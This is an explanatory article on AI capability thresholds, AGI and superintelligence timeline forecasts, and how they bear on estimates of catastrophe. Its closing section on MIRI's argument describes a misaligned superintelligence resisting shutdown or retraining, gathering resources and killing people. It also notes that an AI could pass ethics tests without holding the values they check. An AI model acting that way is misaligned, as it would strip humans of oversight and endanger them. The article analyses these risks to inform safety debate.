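# Capability thresholds in AI forecasting: how AGI and superintelligence timelines relate to survival prospects

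## What capability thresholds are and why survival forecasts use them

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which forecasters expect some consequence to become possible, such as AI systems doing AI research on their own or taking power from people. Researchers and AI companies estimate when AI will reach each threshold and argue about which levels of AI humanity could control or survive. The threshold they name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AI will reach a stated threshold, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

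Direct forecasts of human survival are hard to test. Philip Tetlock, who studies how well experts predict, asks forecasters to tie a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is a poor test when the prediction is that everyone dies. AI should reach a capability threshold before any such catastrophe, while people are still alive to check the forecast. A threshold also splits the survival question into two smaller ones: when AI of a given strength will exist, and what is likely to happen once it does.

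### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published working definitions for a series of capability levels. The main ones appear in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the group has since reworded some of them.

The lowest threshold is the automated coder. In its August 2026 wording, the AI Futures Project defines this as the point where the leading AI company would give up all its software engineers rather than its coding AI if it had to choose. Because the choice is between the two as a whole, the AI has to cover the full range of coding work but need not beat the engineers at every task.

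The next threshold is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the same kind of test. An AI company has reached this level if it would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This level differs from the automated coder mostly in research taste, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with an automated coder can run its experiments faster but may still need people to decide which ones are worth running.

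Expert-level AI is broader, being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law and medicine as well as machine learning. The AI Futures Project calls it top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, and Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scored 2,400 on a chess-like rating scale and the best human scored 2,800, a superintelligence would have to score 3,600. The rule is clear where such a scale exists, but most cognitive work has none, and the group itself describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

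AGI has no fixed place in this series. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it plots its AGI forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a much lower bar, the median human level on most cognitive tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has surveyed definitions of AGI. They include the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and purely financial tests such as $100 billion in profits. METR's own definition requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

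Part of the trouble is that there is no single human level to match. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* explains that people differ enormously in their ability at any given task, and that an AI can be far above them in one ability while well below them in another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a system's whole cognitive profile alongside any single AGI score.

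Readers can learn very little from a forecast date for AGI unless they know which definition it uses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and fail under another. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced median dates for AGI almost seventy years apart depending on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds forecasts with several different targets, including the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, the automation of AI research and large economic effects.

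### Matching humans, automating research, taking over

Writers also use "the threshold" to mean different things. Some mean the point at which AI matches humans. Others mean the point at which AI can automate AI research, because AI might then speed up its own progress. Still others mean the point at which AI could take control from humanity if it tried. AI could reach these points at different times, though many discussions assume it will reach them together.

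AI systems can be much better at large, easily checked programming projects than at AI research. In early 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set AI systems to work on two very large programming projects whose results were easy to check. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" is software engineering) reports that the systems completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. They could write their own tests and keep correcting their code against them, so single mistakes rarely mattered. On a hard AI research task, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because the AI was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

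Redwood Research takes this uneven profile to an extreme with a hypothetical AI that completes easily checked software tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people do, but is otherwise no better than the models of early 2026. Redwood Research expects that AI research would speed up massively. That speed-up is the reason to watch for research automation, yet the system would still fall short of a competent professional in work that calls for judgement. Whether it could take over is a separate question, since it might be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at running anything afterwards.

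AI systems have improved since those trials. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was citing preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Models' abilities are still uneven, but the weak spots change from one model to the next.

An AI could also match humans, in the sense of equaling one good professional at everything, without being able to overpower them. *Four Phases of AGI* notes that large corporations and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people, so many orders of magnitude may lie between outcompeting a person and outcompeting a society. That comparison probably overstates the safety margin, because a headcount leaves out advantages that *Keep the Future Human* lists: operators can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run it faster by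 adding computing power, and merge skills from one copy into another.

Whether an AI can match humans or automate research depends mainly on the AI, but whether it can take over also depends on the opposition it faces. For this reason, *Four Phases of AGI* defines superintelligence by the balance of power, as the level at which AI would dominate humanity in a global struggle. The essay also proposes the name "g(doom)" for the level of general capability at which deploying a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would leave humanity in desperate trouble. Better security and control methods could raise that level without any change to the AI, while weak defences would lower it, perhaps below the human level.

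### What a P(doom) figure refers to

The outcomes, like the thresholds, need careful definitions. Extinction means every human dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. AI takeover means AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not everyone dies.

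AI takeover and human extinction can happen together, but either can happen without the other. An AI could take over and leave people alive, or a human group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone without an AI takeover. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, covers takeover and whether a misaligned AI would kill us as separate topics.

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and it can refer to any of these events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses it to mean only human extinction. Other speakers don't specify the event. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might soon "no longer be in control of our future". The AI commentator Zvi reproduces the exchange that followed in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.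 In it, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence. METR's account of "loss of control" is similarly broad, ranging from people passively giving up oversight to AI actively undermining it.

People restating a forecast can change its deadline as easily as the event it describes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes the remark correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is a far more alarming claim.

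A person who gives 30% and a person who gives 10% may agree, if the higher figure is for takeover and the lower for extinction. But forecasts of different events can still conflict. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. That estimate is incompatible with Hubinger's, because a disaster that kills everyone also kills the first billion. Readers can check forecasts against each other this way when the deadlines are stated and one event includes the other, but not when they have only a bare P(doom).

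### How dates enter the total risk

Once someone has fixed a threshold and an outcome, a simple identity from probability theory connects timelines with survival:

Total risk is the probability that the threshold arrives in a given period, multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it arrives then, summed over all periods.

The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, including that AI never reaches the threshold. The "never" case also carries risk, since weaker AI can do harm. The table applies the identity to two imaginary people, using invented numbers. The two people agree entirely about when superintelligence will arrive but disagree about what happens afterward.

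| Arrival of superintelligence | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival, first person | Risk given arrival, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 or later, or never | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total risk** | | **28%** | **10%** |

Now suppose new evidence makes earlier arrival more likely, so that the arrival probabilities become 70%, 20% and 10%. The first person's total rises from 28% to 33%. The second person's stays at 10%, because they think the danger is the same whenever superintelligence arrives.

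A timeline forecast estimates only how likely AI is to reach a capability threshold at different dates. Estimating the risk if AI reaches it requires separate judgments about whether safety methods will work, how companies and governments will behave, and how much preparation a given number of years would allow.

The two factors also have to be estimated for the same scenario. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Multiplying their probabilities by a risk estimate that assumes governments will step in would mix two scenarios.

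The risk given arrival also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is the automated coder, the risk covers everything afterwards, including all of takeoff and whatever people do during it. If the threshold is superintelligence, much of that has already happened when the AI arrives. The same person can therefore consistently assign quite different conditional risks to the two thresholds.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

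The debate over which threshold matters has four main positions. The first is to stop before AGI or before superintelligence, because its supporters do not expect humanity to control AI past that point. The second is to stop at expert-level AI and use it for safety work while it cannot yet disempower humanity. A third group doubts that any single threshold decides the outcome and focuses on how AI and society change along the way. A fourth group wants to reach AGI soon and would accept only a short delay.

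They differ on four questions. The first is how long the interval between AGI and superintelligence will last, which determines how much anyone could do during it. The second is whether safety methods that work on weaker AI will keep working on stronger AI. The third is whether people can recognise a threshold in time and then stay below it, which any plan to stop or hold depends on. The fourth is whether later arrival lowers the risk, and the two people in the table disagree about this.

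## How forecasters estimate when each threshold will be reached

Forecasters estimate when a threshold will be reached in two main ways. Some extend a measured trend until it reaches the level they think the threshold requires. They have to choose the measure, the growth rate and the required level, and each choice can move the date by years. Others collect estimates from a group of people and report the median, the date that half the estimates fall before.

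### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR first has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks. AI systems usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often at longer ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

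P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and it may not be able to work unattended for 12 hours.

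Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 167 times as long, which takes 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 2,000 hours in about 30 months, in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 52 months, until mid-2030.

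There is evidence for both rates. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, was using four months and his colleague Eli Lifland four and a half.

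The required horizon is much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland's figure in the group's previous model was 125 years. The table shows how these choices change the date, starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
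|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

The estimated date also depends on the required success rate. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is for 80% success, and an AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon were one-eighth as long, it would take three more doublings to meet the requirement, which would add a year at the faster rate.

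All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling instead takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI reaches a one-year horizon in late 2027 instead of mid-2028, and a 125-year horizon in autumn 2028 instead of late 2030. At that rate, an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months. Forecasters call this kind of trend superexponential.

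The AI Futures Project has a simple argument for expecting small improvements in an AI to eventually make its time horizon grow without limit. If an AI starts a task with a head start over a person but makes less progress per hour, the person catches up after a time equal to the head start divided by the difference in speed. That time is the AI's horizon. As the AI's speed approaches the person's, the difference shrinks towards zero, so the horizon grows without limit.

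A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, who trained as a physicist, objected to this. He argued that a software engineer does at most about ten years of uninterrupted engineering in a career, so an AI that was reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, without an infinite horizon. He also pointed out that extra computing time on a problem tends to improve AI performance less and less, whereas the argument depends on steady progress. He may well be right that horizons stay finite, but they could still grow faster than they do now as AI systems get close to matching people on long projects, and a few faster doublings are enough to move the date by a year.

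This dispute is one reason METR's Thomas Kwa distrusts the method. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he reports that changing only the setting for superexponential growth in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can define time horizons precisely enough to determine the right value for that setting.

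METR also regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable, because too few of its current tasks take people longer than that. Once an AI succeeds at most of the tasks, METR has little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate substantially. Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit, so forecasters have no reliable readings for the models that would show whether the trend is speeding up.

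Even a reliable measurement covers only tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours tidy problems over messy real work. He finds much shorter horizons on real tasks in data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. A forecaster who accepts his argument can either require a longer horizon on METR's tasks before counting a threshold as reached, or stop using those tasks.

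A different criticism would imply earlier dates. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that METR tested most models with basic scaffolding, the software that lets an AI use tools and keep track of its work. Better scaffolding could split a long project into pieces that the AI can check one by one. The AI Futures Project replied that METR had since compared its set-up with commercial ones and become more confident in its own, but accepted that the concern might justify a somewhat lower requirement.

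### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started giving most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, but that they are much less uncertain about the uplift it would provide.

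The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An engineer with no AI has an uplift of 1x, so subtracting one leaves only the extra speed from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

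His starting figure of 2x falls between estimates from very different kinds of evidence. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. Starting from 1.04x would take about 44 months and delay the automated coder to spring 2030, while starting from 4x would take about 13 months and bring it forward to autumn 2027.

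The doubling time comes largely from the same Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that rise implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues raise it to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo himself uses five months, partly because other researchers he respects believe growth is slower. His forecast would move to November 2027 with a doubling time of three and a half months, and to early 2030 with one of ten months.

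Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the surveys overstate the extra speed but still give the right doubling time. If they have exaggerated more as the models have improved, the doubling time is wrong too.

The uplift target matters less. An automated coder that needed 10x uplift would arrive after about 16 months, and one that needed 32x, the median in the group's full model, would arrive only nine months later, after about 25. By contrast, the choice of target horizon in the table above moved the date by three and a half years, even at the faster rate.

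The group's third method uses revenue. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on it. Lifland and colleagues extend that relationship to guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. If, hypothetically, an automated coder corresponded to ten times today's revenue, the company would reach that level in 14 to 17 months.

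Companies report revenue more reliably than employees report their own productivity, but revenue is only loosely connected to coding ability. A company can earn more by moving computing power from research to customers, or by raising its profit margins, without its AI getting better. The forecasters try to allow for this when they choose their numbers.

Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results into one distribution. All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

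They then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moves his forecast later because the model may contain mistakes nobody has found. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

The group calls for governments to slow AI down in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its forecast dates assume no such slowdown, so if government intervention delayed a threshold past its forecast date, that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

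### METR's simpler model

Kwa's alternative, published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Instead of time horizons, he uses the share of AI research that AI systems can do themselves, which he calls f. He assumes that people do the rest and are always the bottleneck, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). This is 2x when AI does half the work and 100x when it does 99%.

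Two equations drive the model. The first gives the growth of software efficiency S, which measures how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. More automation speeds up research, which raises S and allows further automation.

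A rough calculation using the middle of Kwa's ranges shows where his date comes from. On the S-shaped curve, about 17 times more effective compute takes automation from 50% to 73%. Further 17-fold increases take it to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%. In his model, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. If that rate stayed constant, each step would take a little over a year. He assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research then, so automation would reach 99% in late 2031.

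Kwa's simulations also let automation speed up research and let growth in computing power slow after 2029. Their median date is in 2032, though his note says "mid-2032" in one place and "late 2032" in another. The date depends most on how quickly extra capability turns into extra automation and on how quickly improvements get harder to find. He found that both would have to be near the slow end of their ranges to push the date past 2036.

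Kwa's model still produces extremely capable AI in the early 2030s, even though he made several assumptions that delay the date. In the model, AI never automates all of the work and never gets better at research taste. But the parameter values are educated guesses, and he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours. He also sees no good way to test it on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

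His threshold also differs slightly from the AI Futures Project's. At 99% automation, people still do the last 1%, and research can go only as fast as they finish it. A company with an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher would not have this bottleneck.

### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR published direct evidence on how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

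The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7x coding uplift, because progress also depends on computing power and on work other than coding. In August, the probability of this much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues said they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI, their term for expert-level AI, before 2028.

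The forecasters first tried several simple extrapolations. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028.

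They also ran many simulations with their existing model and kept only those that showed a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, because that ruled out many of the runs with the most explosive growth. This kind of filtering keeps only runs that had been given a very low probability in the model, and the forecasters haven't settled why the model was so far off.

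Most of the extrapolations also rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so a mistake in the Anthropic data would shift several of the dates together. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

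METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison. METR also warned that its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. Employees using Anthropic's newest model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence.

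Others who accept METR's findings draw more cautious conclusions. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some forecasters are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

### Surveys, panels and forecasting platforms

The other way to get a date is to ask many people. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

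An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap between the two answers probably arises because people find it easier to imagine AI doing tasks than to imagine it being able to replace every worker. The survey also took place before most of the progress that the trend forecasters rely on.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date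 was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the estimated dates earlier, because it leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't. The median expert's answers put the chance of AGI this century at 80% and, if it does arrive, the chance that it comes by 2050 at half. Together they imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and update them as news comes in. It has two popular questions on AGI, each with its own list of tests. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The harder question adds a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the median forecast was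 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question.

| Forecast | Threshold | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
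| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Same | 2116 |

Company leaders also give dates, usually with looser definitions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He knows a great deal about unreleased systems, but he has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to pay attention.

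### Definitions and real disagreement

Forecasts made in 2026 range from about 2028 to about 2050, partly because they use different definitions. Harder tests can make the forecast date about four years later, judging by the two Metaculus questions, which many similar forecasters answer.

Differences in definition can't explain most of the remaining disagreement, because the forecasters with early dates don't always use easier thresholds. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029. TED-AI must match top human experts, which is a higher standard than beating 90th-percentile professionals. Yet his date was about 20 years earlier than the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave that spring. If both had used the same definition, the gap would probably have been slightly wider.

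Kokotajlo assumes that only technical limits slow AI down, whereas the experts may have allowed for regulation, wars or a collapse in investment. Someone who expected those things to delay AI by many years could agree with Kokotajlo about the technology and still answer 2040. The institute's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 narrows the gap by making the experts' dates earlier. Nobody has asked the two groups the same question under the same conditions, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from disagreement. But a reasonable reading is that definitions account for a few years of it and that most of it is real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

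The choice of definition also matters less to forecasters who expect AI to improve quickly. Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder was mid-2028, only about a year before his median for TED-AI, because he expects AI that can code to speed up later AI progress. For someone who expects slow progress, the same two thresholds could be decades apart.

Much of the disagreement is about whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to ordinary work. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that it carries over slowly. METR's report suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it measures the speedup largely with checkable tasks. Both could be right if AI companies are getting much faster at raising scores while their systems improve only gradually at open-ended projects. In that case, an automated coder might arrive years before AI that can do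 every professional's job.

### How past forecasts have done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the forecast that people have checked most closely. It describes superhuman AI emerging during 2027. The group later clarified that this had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Such a detailed story is almost certain to get some details wrong, so the group also grades its overall pace.

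In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August they raised this to between 70% and 90%. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over more coding in early 2026, and its claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind still looked right. It incorrectly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

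The authors graded their own predictions, and the August figure depends on which measures they include. They dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping software research at the start of the scenario, which made progress on that measure look much slower than on the others.

The group's dates have moved a lot in both directions. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said publicly that he now expected things to take longer, Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. The following month, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and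 Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Then, in November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher, a higher threshold, fell from about 2030 to 2027.

The group forecast later dates in December 2025 partly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR found that this speedup was surprisingly high at Anthropic. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence comes in, but a median that moves by three years within a few months is a poor basis for any plan that needs the date to be right within a year or two.

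Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it fell well short. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that for 2026 Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x. METR's estimate for Anthropic was considerably higher.

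Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave, on average, a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

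That record is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The panels underestimated progress on benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. Their AGI question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a forecaster could be wrong about the benchmarks and still be right that AI will take decades to master all of that work.

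## The case for stopping before AGI or superintelligence

Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous can be wrong by years, so some researchers want governments to stop its development well before then. They disagree about where to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants a halt before AI can automate AI research, because it expects superintelligence to follow quickly and kill everyone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow stronger AI than MIRI, but not AI that can match top experts at nearly all intellectual work without human help.

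### MIRI's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that superintelligence will cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods and understanding like today's. *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter statement of the case, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

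The argument has three main premises:

1. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
2. An AI that could take over would be in a situation that no weaker AI had been in, so tests on weaker AI cannot show how it would behave.
3. If that AI has the wrong goals, people will not be able to correct them.

AI companies train an AI by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals directly, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave us a taste for sugar and fat. That taste kept our ancestors well fed, and it became a bad guide to nutrition once people could make junk food. MIRI expects an AI's goals to fit its developers' wishes during training and to diverge from them once the AI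 has new options.

Failures of existing models give this premise some support. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how Elon Musk's company xAI told its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could back them up. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, and Musk complained that the problem lay too deep in the model for new instructions to fix. The episode shows that developers control behaviour imprecisely, but it is weak evidence that a stronger AI would have goals incompatible with human survival, since models behave roughly as intended most of the time. MIRI replies that good behaviour is little evidence of an AI's goals, because an AI can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics.

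MIRI believes the wrong goals would be deadly because an AI has to be persistent to complete long projects. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it always plays to win. A superintelligence that pursued a goal in the same way would treat people who might switch it off or retrain it as obstacles. It would also have reason to gather resources, since they help with almost any goal. It could kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or people could die because its plans were incompatible with their survival.

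Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before AI can take over and a period after. In the first period, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. In the second, an attempt to take over would succeed, so the AI must never make one. Developers can test weak AI as much as they want, but they cannot safely find out what an AI does once it can take over, much as engineers can test a rocket's parts on the ground but can fix very little after launch. MIRI describes developers as having to succeed on the "first critical try". Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the problem is impossible. They believe people could solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if a failure did not kill everyone.

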